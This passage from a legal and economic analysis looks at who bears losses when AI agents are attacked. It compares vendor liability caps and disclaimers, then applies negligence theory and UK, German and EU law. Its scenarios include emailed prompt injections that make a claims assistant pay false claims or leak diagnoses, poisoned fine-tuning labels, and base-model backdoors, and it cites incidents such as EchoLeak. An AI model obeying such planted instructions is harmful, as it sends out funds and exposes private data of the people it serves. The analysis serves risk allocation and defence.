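| Cognition | 12 months' payments, or twice that for security breaches | Yes, at twice 12 months' payments | No |

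These are the general caps. Some of the providers' own indemnities, mostly for copyright claims, fall outside them.

The four companies also ask for different indemnities. Anthropic's customers must cover third-party claims "related to" their inputs, except to the extent that the allegation arises from Anthropic's own breach or violation of law. This could include a lawsuit over an email with hidden instructions. Cognition's customers must cover intellectual property claims about their data, and claims based on gross negligence, wilful misconduct or unauthorised use. A lawsuit by claimants over a leak would not obviously fit any of these categories.

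OpenAI's terms create a further risk for a company that runs a public chatbot. Customers may not bypass OpenAI's safety measures, extract data in ways it does not permit, or "permit End Users to" do so. An attacker who types a prompt injection into the chatbot is an end user. OpenAI could argue that the customer broke the agreement and must pay for any resulting third-party claims. The customer would say that it never permitted the attack, which seems the more natural reading. But OpenAI also makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, including activity by people who use its models through a customer's application.

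### What the insurer would recover from a $3 million loss

Suppose the attack costs the insurer $3 million. The 300 false payments account for $600,000, and the other $2.4 million is business lost after news of the leak. The insurer pays the provider $200,000 a year. If it can prove that the provider is liable, and the $600,000 counts as direct loss, the most it can recover under different terms is:

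| Contract terms | Most the insurer can recover | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No exclusion and no cap | $3,000,000 | 100% |
| Exclusion of consequential loss only | $600,000 | 20% |
| The exclusion and a cap of two years' fees | $400,000 | 13.3% |
| The exclusion and a cap of one year's fees | $200,000 | 6.7% |
| Valid disclaimer of all agents' actions | Nothing | 0% |

With a one-year cap, the insurer bears at least $2.8 million of the loss. If it must also indemnify the provider for a claimants' lawsuit that costs $500,000, its total rises to at least $3.3 million, more than the attack itself cost.

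The cap can be well below a year's fees, because most of these companies count only what the customer paid in the 12 months before the event. If the insurer pays monthly and the attack comes after three months, it has paid $50,000 and can recover at most 1.7% of its loss. Docker counts only payments for the service concerned. If $60,000 of the $200,000 is for the fraud classifier, the insurer could recover at most $60,000 after a poisoning attack on that classifier.

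An exception to one limit may make no difference while the other limit still applies. OpenAI's May 2025 terms lift the exclusion of indirect loss if OpenAI breaks its own promised security measures, but they keep the cap. In the $3 million example, the direct loss alone exceeds the $200,000 cap, so the exception adds nothing. If a leak instead caused $50,000 of direct loss and $2.95 million of indirect loss, the exception would raise the maximum recovery from $50,000 to $200,000. According to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, the version dated 1 January 2026 still excludes indirect loss and sets the cap at 12 months' payments.

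Two clauses in Cognition's contract appear to conflict over security breaches. One says that neither party is liable for a "breach of data or system security". The other sets a higher cap on liability for data and security breaches, at twice the last 12 months' payments, "notwithstanding anything in this agreement to the contrary". Cognition could argue that the second clause only sets a maximum and creates no liability. A customer could reply that nobody would set a special cap for losses that are never payable. The customer's reading makes better sense of the contract as a whole, but the insurer would have to win that argument to recover $400,000.

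Vendors accept much less liability for trial and beta services. Docker limits its liability for the free version of Gordon, which it classes as a trial service, to $100. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for beta services to $1,000 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is less. OpenAI accepts no liability for beta services. New agent features often come out first as betas, so customers may have the least protection when they use the features that have been tested least.

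The terms may also have changed since the customer signed up. Anthropic's changes normally take effect 30 days after it posts them, and Docker can modify its terms by posting a new version with an effective date. The Docker wording that PromptArmor quotes differs from the August 2026 text, although the substance is much the same. The insurer would need to find the version in force on the date of the attack.

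### Losses further up the supply chain

Suppose the insurer's provider has a contract with the model developer and pays it $40,000 a year for access to the model, on terms like OpenAI's or Anthropic's. If the provider had to pay the insurer $200,000, it could recover at most $40,000 from the developer under the general cap, and only if the developer had broken its contract with the provider. The insurer usually has no contract with the developer.

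The provider may also owe the developer money. OpenAI requires customers to cover third-party claims related to the applications they build, such as the claims assistant. If claimants sued the developer over the leak, the developer could pass the cost to the provider, which might then try to pass it to the insurer.

Models on the same cloud marketplace can come from different sellers on different terms. *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists the terms for other companies' models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Anthropic sells its own models there, and its terms of 18 August 2025 closely follow its usual commercial terms, including the one-year cap. AWS itself sells Alibaba's Qwen models there, but classes them as third-party content and applies their open licences. Anthropic disclaims responsibility for the marketplace platforms, so after an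 attack a customer would have to establish whether the fault lay in the model or in the cloud service around it.

### What providers do accept

Providers accept most responsibility for claims that their products infringe someone else's intellectual property. Anthropic will defend paying customers, without a cap, against claims about its services, its training data or its models' outputs. OpenAI's indemnity for model outputs is also uncapped, but it does not apply if the customer ignored relevant safety features or had no right to use its input or fine-tuning files. Docker's indemnity covers only US patents and copyrights and excludes outputs. Cognition's covers its services but excludes customer data, which Cognition defines to include outputs.

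An output indemnity might apply when training-data extraction leads to a copyright claim, depending on who holds the indemnity. For example, an outsider could get the insurer's assistant to write out pages of a copyrighted novel, and the publisher could sue the insurer. If the assistant instead wrote out a claimant's medical letter, the claimant would sue over privacy, which these indemnities do not cover.

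All four companies also restrict training on customer data. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on customer content unless the customer opts in to a separate programme, and the other three need the customer's consent. This is probably the companies' most useful promise against membership inference and extraction, though they do not present it as a defence against either. It would offer little protection for the insurer's 50,000 claims, since the insurer handed them over for training.

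Most security promises commit the provider only to making an effort. Docker promises to maintain "reasonable" measures and to report a confirmed breach of customer data within 24 hours if possible. OpenAI promises to follow its stated security measures and to provide independent audit reports on request. A provider can keep these promises and still suffer a successful prompt injection attack, because no current defence stops every attack. The insurer would have a stronger claim if it could identify a basic measure that the provider had left out, such as limiting each search to the sender's own file.

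Confidentiality clauses can be stricter than promises of reasonable security. OpenAI promises not to disclose a customer's confidential information to third parties except as the agreement allows, so a leak might break that promise even if OpenAI's security measures were reasonable. Docker makes a similar promise, but its agent clause overrides the rest of the agreement. If an agent sent out a confidential file, Docker could argue that the customer had disclosed it.

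Some providers bar customers from submitting sensitive data. Unless it agrees otherwise in writing, Cognition forbids customers to submit health information, birth dates or bank account numbers, and accepts no liability for personal data submitted in breach of its rules. An insurer could hardly process a disability claim without submitting such data, so it would need Cognition's written agreement first.

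OpenAI also warrants that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". If the documentation stated that an agent always asks before making a payment, and an injected instruction made the agent pay without asking, the customer could point to a specific promise that OpenAI had broken. The cap would still limit how much the customer could recover.

SafePrompt, whose business is stopping these attacks, also supplies its service "as is" and excludes indirect loss. Under its terms, if a prompt injection gets through, the company is not liable beyond its general limit, which is the greater of $100 and the last 12 months' payments. An insurer that paid $50 a month for the protection and lost $600,000 to an email the service missed could recover at most $600.

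## The argument that whoever supplies the inputs should bear the loss

Providers can defend these terms on grounds other than bargaining power. Their usual defence is that the attack arrived through something the customer supplied. At its strongest, the argument has five premises:

1. The customer chooses what the assistant reads, what data the provider trains it on and what it may do.
2. The provider cannot inspect that material, and the contract often forbids it to try.
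3. No known defence stops every attack, so even a careful provider will sometimes fail.
4. All customers use the same model and software. One flaw could harm them all at once, and unlimited liability could then exceed the provider's entire revenue.
5. The price is low because the customer carries the risk. A customer who wants the provider to carry it should expect to pay more.

Vendors make parts of this argument in negotiations. They point out that customers' inputs can substantially shape an AI system's output and that open-ended liability is hard to reconcile with the fees, according to *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a guide to AI contracts from the law firm Morgan Lewis. All five premises contain some truth, but they make a better case for limiting the provider's liability than for removing it.

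### Who chooses the inputs, and who can inspect them

The claim that the customer is in control is most convincing for permissions. The insurer decides whether its assistant can pay claims, and the provider cannot easily know whether a particular claims team needs access to medical files. Deliverance AI, a London startup, sells banks a system for controlling AI agents. *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these agents get only the tools and data that an administrator approves.

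The argument is much weaker for hostile text. The insurer chose to let the assistant read emailed claims, but a claimant wrote the hidden instructions, and nobody at the insurer had seen them. In the Ask Gordon attack, the planted text was in the provider's own public catalogue. Taken literally, the rule would make the attacker bear the loss. To make the customer bear it instead, the provider has to show that the customer was better able to stop the attack.

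CoSAI publishes a table that assigns responsibility for each kind of text in a model's input. In a finished application, the customer is responsible for what its users type, and the application developer is responsible for the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the prompts that control planning and tool use. A customer that builds on a managed platform shares responsibility for retrieved documents, while one that runs everything itself is solely responsible for them. The table has no row for an email from a stranger, but such an email seems closer to a retrieved document than to a user's question, because the provider's software collects it and places it in the input.

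The second premise does not distinguish inspection by people from inspection by software. A confidentiality clause may stop the provider's staff from reading claims, and a promise to delete inputs may stop them from studying an attack afterwards. But the provider's software already handles every email and can scan it automatically. In its guidance on shared responsibility, Microsoft calls for a system that filters harmful instructions before they reach the model, and for "deep inspection" of the content an application sends. It has built safety systems into its own AI services. The insurer is no better placed to find hidden text, and if its staff had to check every email first, they would be doing much of the work it bought the assistant to do.

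The premise mostly fails for training data. The insurer gave the provider its 50,000 claims to process, and software can look for suspicious patterns without any employee reading a claim.

### What follows if no defence is complete

Mick McNeil, Deliverance AI's chief executive, told Constantin that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection." That is a good reason for a provider not to guarantee security, but it does not excuse leaving out an obvious precaution.

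Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. A provider can fairly object to strict liability because some attacks will always succeed, but a careful provider would owe nothing for those attacks under a negligence rule.

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested a formula for reasonable care. A party is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998), in an encyclopedia entry on liability rules, compare the burden of each extra precaution with the reduction in expected loss it brings. Suppose the provider could restrict every search to the sender's own file for $4,000 per customer a year, and this would cut the annual chance of a $2.4 million leak from 2% to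 0.5%. The expected saving is 1.5% of $2.4 million, or $36,000 a year, so leaving the restriction out would be negligent even though it wouldn't stop every attack. If the restriction cost $60,000 a year, leaving it out would not be negligent.

McNeil's company assumes that some injections will get through. It limits access, can require a named person to approve important steps, and lets anyone with authority stop an agent. If filters are unreliable, a provider has more reason to add such measures.

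A practical weakness of a negligence rule is that a court would have to estimate probabilities that nobody knows well. Attack success rates, for example, depend heavily on who is attacking. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of liability, explains that firms tend to take more care than is worthwhile when courts may misjudge it. A provider worried about liability might make its assistant ask for approval so often that it saved the insurer little time.

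### One flaw, every customer

Suppose the provider has 500 customers like the insurer, each paying $200,000 a year, so its revenue is $100 million. Each year, every customer has a 1% chance of losing $600,000 to an attack. The expected annual loss is $6,000 per customer, or $3 million in all, which the provider could cover by raising prices 3%.

If the attacks were unrelated, about five customers would suffer one in a typical year and almost never more than 15, so the provider would rarely owe more than $9 million. But if all 500 customers share a flaw and attackers exploit it everywhere, the provider would owe nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $300 million in the other. The average is $3 million a year in both cases, but in the second the provider would need three years' revenue to pay the $300 million.

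The danger of a mass attack is the providers' best argument for a limit on liability. Shavell's analysis partly supports it. If the party that pays is averse to risk and cannot insure, the best level of liability is somewhat below the full harm, though still above zero. A provider might also want a limit on its total payments, since even with a cap of one year's fees per customer, it would lose all of its $100 million revenue if every customer had a valid claim. But the danger of a mass attack does not justify a disclaimer that also covers an attack on one customer.

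Shared software also makes prevention cheaper. If the provider spends $1 million on separating the assistant's reading functions from its payment functions, the cost is $2,000 per customer. The insurer could not do that work without access to the provider's code. When Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, it protected every Copilot customer at once.

If the provider disclaims the $300 million loss, the total stays the same but falls on 500 insurers, at $600,000 each. They might absorb it more easily than the provider could, which is a benefit of spreading the risk. But the provider would have less reason to spend the $1 million.

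### Whether the price reflects the risk

The Coase theorem supports the premise about price. It holds that parties who can bargain freely will agree on an efficient arrangement, whoever the law would otherwise hold liable. Unlike a driver and a pedestrian before an accident, the provider and the insurer can bargain, because they sign a contract. If both understood the risk, the insurer might choose a low price and bear the losses itself.

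In Shavell's model, this depends on whether customers can see the risk. Suppose competition keeps prices at cost, and two providers offer the same assistant. One charges $200,000 and takes few precautions, so a customer has a 5% chance a year of losing $600,000, an expected loss of $30,000. The other spends $12,000 more on precautions, charges $212,000 and reduces the chance to 1%, for an expected loss of $6,000. Including expected losses, the first provider costs the customer $230,000 and the second $218,000. Customers who can see this will choose the second, even if both providers disclaim all liability.

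If customers know only the average risk in the market, they will buy the $200,000 version. The careful provider cannot recover the $12,000 it spends on care, so in Shavell's model firms without liability take no care. Liability corrects this because the careless provider would have to charge $230,000 to cover its customers' losses, and the careful one only $218,000.

The insurer's position is closer to that of these poorly informed customers. Some model developers publish attack success rates, but a rate for the underlying model does not show how the provider's assistant would perform with its own tools and permissions. The insurer sees the provider's test results only if the provider shares them. In *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*, Barry quotes Mark Khater, head of a research centre at the University of Cambridge, who expects future lawsuits to depend on what the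 provider knew about the system's limitations and when.

Acceptance of the terms is therefore weak evidence that a customer chose the risk. Shavell notes that people who underestimate a risk tend to reject a fuller warranty, because it seems to add more to the price than it is worth. The terms may also reflect little thought about AI. Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer of the contract-software company Agiloft, told Barry that they follow standard practice for business software. Khater thinks that approach suited tools whose operator controls the output but does not work when an agent acts without anyone reviewing each step.

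Pursuing claims also costs money, which favours the providers. Shavell cites estimates that the accident liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. At that rate, $6,000 of expected compensation would cost another $6,000 to deliver, and the benefit of liability in the example would fall from $12,000 to $6,000. Leaving small losses with the customer may well be cheaper.

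### Placing the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply

Guido Calabresi, one of the founders of the economic analysis of law, proposed placing liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could prevent the accident at the lowest cost. The aim is to minimise the total cost of accidents, including the cost of preventing them, spreading the losses and running the legal system. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, ask which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the result. A court using this test need not decide whether that party should have prevented the particular accident.

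Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* describes a 2003 case in which a girl fell against the glass wall of her school gym during a supervised exercise. The school started using unbreakable glass only afterwards. A court in Venice found the public authorities negligent and added that the cost should fall on whoever could best control the risk and invest in reducing it. The girl could have avoided the danger only by giving up the class. Similarly, when the assistant's design causes a loss, the only precaution the insurer can take is to stop using the product.

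Calabresi's test works best when either party could prevent the accident alone. Shavell points out that it does not fit cases in which both can reduce the risk and neither can eliminate it. There the aim is to minimise

x + y + p(x, y)h

where x is the provider's spending on care, y is the customer's, h is the harm, and p(x, y) is the probability of the harm given both. In the example of the two providers, the insurer was already taking its own precautions. Suppose those cost $5,000 a year, for setting payment limits and checking unusual claims. If either side can leave out its precautions, there are four possibilities:

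| Who takes care | Cost of care | Annual chance of a $600,000 loss | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Provider only | $12,000 | 4% | $24,000 | $36,000 |
| Insurer only | $5,000 | 5% | $30,000 | $35,000 |
| Both | $17,000 | 1% | $6,000 | $23,000 |

The insurer's precautions are the cheapest, so a crude version of Calabresi's test would place the whole loss on the insurer. A full disclaimer does the same. The insurer then spends $5,000 on precautions. If customers can't see and reward the provider's care, the provider spends nothing, and the total cost is $35,000. Making the provider pay for every loss raises the total to $36,000, because the insurer no longer has a financial reason to be careful.

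A conditional rule can bring the total down to $23,000. If the provider pays only when it has been negligent, it will spend $12,000 to avoid an expected bill of $30,000. The insurer then bears the remaining loss, so it will spend $5,000 to reduce its expected loss from $24,000 to $6,000. The provider could instead be liable unless the insurer was careless. The insurer would then spend $5,000 to keep its right to compensation, and the provider would spend $12,000 to reduce its expected payments from $30,000 to $6,000. The only difference is that the insurer bears the remaining $6,000 under the first rule and the provider bears it under the second.

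A liability cap can undo this. If the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees of $200,000, its expected liability for negligence falls from $30,000 to $10,000. This is less than the $12,000 cost of care, so the provider skips the precautions. The total is $35,000, the same as under a full disclaimer, though the insurer would receive $200,000 after an attack. The result depends on these invented figures, and a provider may also take care to protect its reputation.

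Neither conditional rule gives both sides the right incentive to limit how much they use the technology. The provider decides how many customers can switch on automatic payments, and the insurer decides how many claims to pay that way. Only the party that bears the remaining loss has a reason to limit its use. Shavell proved that no rule based on care alone can solve this, so the choice between the two rules depends on which party's activity is more important to limit.

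### Five cases

| Case | What the developer could do | What the provider could do | What the insurer could do | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hostile email read by the assistant | Train the model to resist | Separate reading from acting, and restrict searches | Set a low payment limit | The provider, if it left out basic precautions; otherwise the insurer |
| Over-wide permissions set by the insurer | Little | Offer narrow settings and safe defaults | Grant only the access needed | The insurer, if narrower settings were available |
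| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Little | Screen the records and avoid automatic retraining | Control the labels and limit records per claimant | Whoever left out its own checks, or both |
| A backdoor in the base model | Control the web data and search the weights | Choose the model carefully and limit what it can do | Almost nothing | The provider, with a claim against the developer |
| Membership inference on the fine-tuned model | Little | Reduce overfitting and hide scores | Leave out sensitive claims | The provider, in most cases |

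Both sides should guard against the hostile email. Only the developer can make a closed model more resistant, and only the provider can redesign the software around it, but the insurer can keep payments small. If the provider took all reasonable precautions and an unusual attack still succeeded, there is a fair case for leaving the loss with the insurer, since the danger of a mass attack matters most here. The provider should pay if one email could trigger a search of every claimant's file.

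Morgan Lewis argues that risk should sit with whoever is best placed to understand, control and mitigate it, and criticises blanket disclaimers for burdening customers with risks they never controlled. But it also recommends excluding the vendor's liability for claims resulting from "customer-supplied inputs". That exclusion is sensible in the firm's example of a customer who provides flawed data for a financial model. If it were applied to a stranger's email, the insurer would bear the loss for something it did not control.

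The providers' argument is strongest when the customer has granted too much access. Suppose the insurer's administrator gives the assistant every medical file to save an hour of configuration. The insurer could have prevented the leak with little effort, and if the provider always paid, customers would have little reason to configure anything properly. The argument is weaker if the product offers only full access or none, or if full access is the default and the provider doesn't tell the customer.

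Often the provider and the customer have both made mistakes. An attack like EchoLeak can exploit a flaw in the provider's product and then reach files that the customer should not have made available to so many employees. Under a comparative negligence rule, each side bears a share of the loss based on how far its care fell short.

Supplying poisoned fine-tuning data is a reason for the customer to bear the loss, but the provider's conduct also matters. The fraud ring's 60 claims came from the insurer's own files. The insurer's staff recorded the false claims as honest, and it could have spotted accounts that sent in many claims. The provider could have screened the records, which takes skills an insurer may lack, and if it retrained automatically on paid claims, it helped the attack. The insurer should bear the loss if it ignored a warning or let anyone edit the labels, and the provider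 should bear it if it trained on the records without any checks.

If the backdoor is in the base model, nothing the insurer supplied caused the harm. The party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost is the developer, with which the insurer has no contract. Making the provider liable would give it a reason to choose developers that document their data controls, and the provider could then claim against the developer.

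This also helps when nobody can establish where a backdoor came from. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause, as Shavell explains. Suppose the evidence suggests a 40% chance that the backdoor came from the developer's web data, a 35% chance that it came from the insurer's claims and a 25% chance that it came from the provider's labelling contractors. If each party is responsible only for its own data, the insurer recovers nothing because no source exceeds 50%. If the provider is responsible to the insurer for both its developer and its contractors, their combined probability is 65%, and the insurer can recover from the provider.

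In membership inference, the leak depends mostly on how the provider trained the model, even though the insurer supplied the records. Reducing overfitting can cost almost nothing, so it is easy to require of the provider. The insurer should share the loss if it included disability claims that the classifier didn't need. Claimants are the people most directly harmed, but they never agreed to the contract and could take no precautions.

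### Shared responsibility as a middle position

Cloud companies and industry groups have developed schemes that divide the work of securing AI between providers and customers. Microsoft distinguishes three layers: the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the use of that application. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security. As in CoSAI's scheme, the customer's share grows as it builds more of the system itself. With Copilot, Microsoft leaves the customer to secure the data and manage how people use the product.

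This fits the five cases better than a rule about inputs does, because it assigns loss according to control. It is less helpful where the parties' tasks overlap. On the Azure AI platform, Microsoft and the customer share responsibility for the model's design, tuning and integration, so it is unclear which of them should have caught a poisoned record. Microsoft also notes that a provider may offer some security controls as settings. A provider could pass a task to its customers by adding a setting, even if few of them understood what it did.

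The Cloud Security Alliance describes a more detailed scheme, with 18 areas of security and a map of who owns each control. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, says the latest version has a dedicated area for model security. Virtualization Review (2026) explains that dividing roles matters because responsibility often spans the model, the application, the customer's environment and the underlying cloud. The Alliance makes an application provider accountable for controls in its own infrastructure and products, and the customer responsible for controls within its own organisation, but an emailed injection passes through both the provider's systems and the customer's.

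The audit section of the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026) gives model providers, orchestrated service providers and application providers largely the same instructions. All three should commission independent assessments at least once a year, with adversarial testing where applicable. Repeating the checks is sensible for security, but if all three skip the testing and an attack succeeds, the guidelines do not help divide the loss.

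CoSAI's scheme requires one accountable party per component, which should avoid this, but its tables do not always make clear who that party is. For fine-tuning, one table makes the model provider accountable and the application developer responsible for the work, with the customer in a supporting role. Another table, for finished applications, makes the customer responsible for selecting training data. CoSAI also counts anyone who significantly modifies a model for distribution as a model provider, so the insurer's provider may hold two of these roles. After the fraud ring's attack, each side could cite a table that favoured it.

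CoSAI holds the user or the user's organisation accountable while a person starts or approves every action, but shifts accountability towards the suppliers as the agent becomes more independent. This differs sharply from the contracts. Docker's terms, for example, keep the customer accountable however independent the agent is.

CoSAI's scheme specifies what evidence each party should keep, including action logs, permission records and the results of tests that stop the agent. These records would help a court decide who had been careless. But CoSAI states that it does not define the consequences of a failure and leaves liability to regulation and contracts. Under terms like Docker's, the insurer could recover nothing even if it used the scheme to show that the provider was accountable for the failed control.

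## Where law and insurance limit the disclaimer

A disclaimer binds only the companies that agreed to it. If hidden instructions in emails make the claims assistant pay $600,000 in false claims, whether the insurer can recover the money from the provider depends on their contract and on how far the law lets one business exclude liability to another. If the same emails make the assistant leak claimants' diagnoses, the claimants have their own rights, which the companies cannot waive for them, and the contract affects only which company ends up paying them.

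### What one business can exclude against another

American contract law varies by state, but courts generally hold businesses to what they signed. Courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, which in most states means one that is extremely one-sided and that the customer had no real choice but to accept. Consumers and very small firms sometimes meet this test, but an insurance company with its own lawyers probably wouldn't.

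Gross negligence is a more promising argument. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a company that monitored fire alarms at a New York office tower failed to pass on a signal, and the fire spread. Its contract excluded liability for negligence and capped the rest at a nominal sum. New York's highest court held that neither clause would protect the company if a jury found gross negligence, which means something close to reckless indifference to other people's rights. California's Civil Code voids terms that excuse fraud, wilful injury or violations of law. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's supreme court applied that rule to damages caps too, but left businesses free to limit liability for an ordinary breach of contract.

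A provider is not grossly negligent when its filter misses a new kind of attack, but it might be if it leaves a flaw open for a year after receiving a detailed report that one email could trigger a search of every claimant's file. Courts may also be more sceptical of a disclaimer by the party that designed or controlled the agent, according to a law firm's analysis described in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026).

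English law is stricter. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can never exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. It can exclude liability for other negligent losses only if the term is reasonable. The same test applies to breach of contract if the customer signed the supplier's written standard terms. The supplier has to prove that the term was reasonable when the parties made the contract. If the term caps liability, the court also considers the supplier's resources and whether it could have bought insurance.

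Two software cases show how the test works. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a software error led a council to set a local tax too low and lose about £1.3 million. The contract capped liability at £100,000, but the courts found the cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance. In *Watford Electronics v Sanderson* (2001), the Court of Appeal upheld a cap equal to the contract price because two experienced companies had negotiated the deal. A cap of one year's fees might therefore survive. A disclaimer of all liability for an agent's actions would be harder to defend, because it would cover even failures that cost almost nothing to prevent.

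German law invalidates standard terms that unreasonably disadvantage the other side, even between businesses. In practice, a supplier's standard terms cannot exclude liability for gross negligence. If the supplier breaches an essential duty through ordinary negligence, the terms can limit compensation to the foreseeable loss typical of that kind of contract, but no lower. Nobody can exclude liability for deliberate harm in advance, even in a negotiated contract. German courts strike out an excessive clause rather than reduce it to what the law allows, and the supplier then faces unlimited statutory liability. A provider that used an American liability cap unchanged in a German contract could therefore lose the cap entirely.

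| Law | Gross negligence | Ordinary negligence |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Exclusions and nominal caps fail | Exclusions usually stand between businesses |
| England | No separate rule; the term must be reasonable | The term must be reasonable |
| Germany, standard terms | Exclusions fail | For essential duties, only a limit to typical, foreseeable loss |

The contract's choice of law can remove these protections. The English Act generally does not apply if a foreign law governs the contract, unless the supplier imposed that law mainly to avoid the Act. It also does not apply to most of these terms if the parties chose English law for a contract that otherwise has no connection to English law. A British or German insurer that accepts an American provider's terms under Californian law may therefore give up its best argument against the disclaimer by doing so.

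### What claimants can demand after a leak

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the insurer is normally the controller of its claims data, because it decides what the data is for, and the provider is its processor. Article 28 allows the insurer to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security. It also makes the provider answerable to the insurer for any company the provider brings in to process the claims, including a model developer. If the provider uses the claims for its own purposes, such as training a product for other customers, it becomes a controller for that use.

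Article 32 requires both companies to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost, but it doesn't require them to guarantee security. In 2023, after hackers stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a successful attack does not prove that the measures were inadequate. But the controller has to prove that they were adequate, and it can't escape liability just because criminals caused the leak. After an emailed prompt injection, the insurer would have to explain why the assistant could search files unrelated to the sender's claim.

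Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial loss and distress. The provider is liable to them only if it broke a duty that the GDPR places on processors or ignored the insurer's lawful instructions. If both companies are liable, each owes the claimants the full amount, and a company that pays it can recover the other's share.

Damages per person can be small. In November 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a case in which outsiders had entered vast quantities of phone numbers into Facebook's contact-import tool to find out whose they were. Like membership inference, the method relied on permitted queries and did not require breaking into a server. The court held that losing control of one's data is itself a harm, suggested that about €100 might be appropriate, and sent the case back to a lower court. At that rate, a leak affecting 5,000 claimants would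 cost €500,000, and courts would probably award more for a diagnosis than for a phone number.

Suppose the insurer pays the whole €500,000 and a court finds the provider 80% responsible. The insurer could claim €400,000 from the provider, but the provider would argue that the contract's cap also applied to that claim. If the contract contained a broad indemnity, the provider might ask the insurer to cover that €400,000. Neither argument would affect the claimants.

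Membership inference and inversion also raise the question of whether the model itself is personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use. The Opinion lists membership inference, model inversion and the regurgitation of training data among the attacks a developer should test the model against.

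Ordinary fine-tuned models would struggle to pass, given how easily Marek and colleagues identified such models' training records. If the claims assistant's training records are as easy to identify, the provider holds personal data for as long as it keeps the model, even after deleting the 50,000 claims. It would then need a legal basis for keeping the model, and a claimant could ask for erasure. The Opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts.

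The GDPR does little to help the insurer recover its own losses. It protects the people the data describes, so who bears the $600,000 in false payments and the business lost after news of a leak still depends on the contract.

### The AI Act's security duty

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to naming the four attacks. It requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and "confidentiality attacks", which would cover membership inference and model inversion. Prompt injection seems to fall under a more general duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's outputs, though the article doesn't name it. For systems that keep learning after launch, the article also requires measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later training. The monthly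 retraining that helped the fraud ring is a similar problem.

This article was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

An insurer's systems may fall outside the EU AI Act's high-risk list. The list covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not AI that handles claims, and the Act's introduction treats the detection of financial fraud as generally not high-risk. Article 15 also doesn't give anyone a right to compensation, though a breach of it could help a victim prove a claim under another law, such as the rules on defective products.

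### What the new product liability rules cover

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and treats software, including cloud software, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, which the European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected in May. National parliaments must write the Directive into their own law, and Germany's bill was still in parliament in June, according to McDermott's *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026).

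The Directive makes a manufacturer liable to the people it protects for harm caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer took reasonable care. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. The injured person's own fault can reduce the manufacturer's liability, but a third party's contribution to the harm, such as an attacker's, does not. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

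But the Directive protects only natural persons, and only against certain kinds of damage:

| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The insurer's 300 false payments | No, the insurer is a company |
| Business the insurer lost after a leak | No |
| A claimant's embarrassment over a leaked diagnosis | No, unless it follows from damage that is covered |
| A claimant's medically recognised depression after the leak | Yes, if a defect caused it |
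| A family's photographs, deleted by a hijacked home assistant | Yes |
| A company's database, deleted by the same method | No, the data is professional |

The Directive covers the destruction or corruption of data but not its leakage, so most harm from membership inference and extraction falls outside it. Harm from prompt injection is more likely to be covered when an agent controls physical equipment or a person's own files. Harm from poisoning could also be covered, for instance if a backdoor made a medical device give a patient the wrong dose.

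Manufacturers have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is weak against claims over prompt injection, which researchers have discussed since 2022. It would be stronger for a backdoor that no known method could find. A manufacturer that still controls its software cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale or came from a missing security update.

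An insurer can occasionally benefit from the Directive indirectly. If it compensates an injured policyholder and takes over that person's rights, it can bring the claim against the manufacturer under those rights rather than under its own contract with the manufacturer.

### What courts have decided so far

As of early December 2026, no published judgment or settlement appears to have compensated anyone for a loss from prompt injection, data poisoning, membership inference or model inversion. Settlements and arbitrations are often confidential, so some compensation may have gone unreported.

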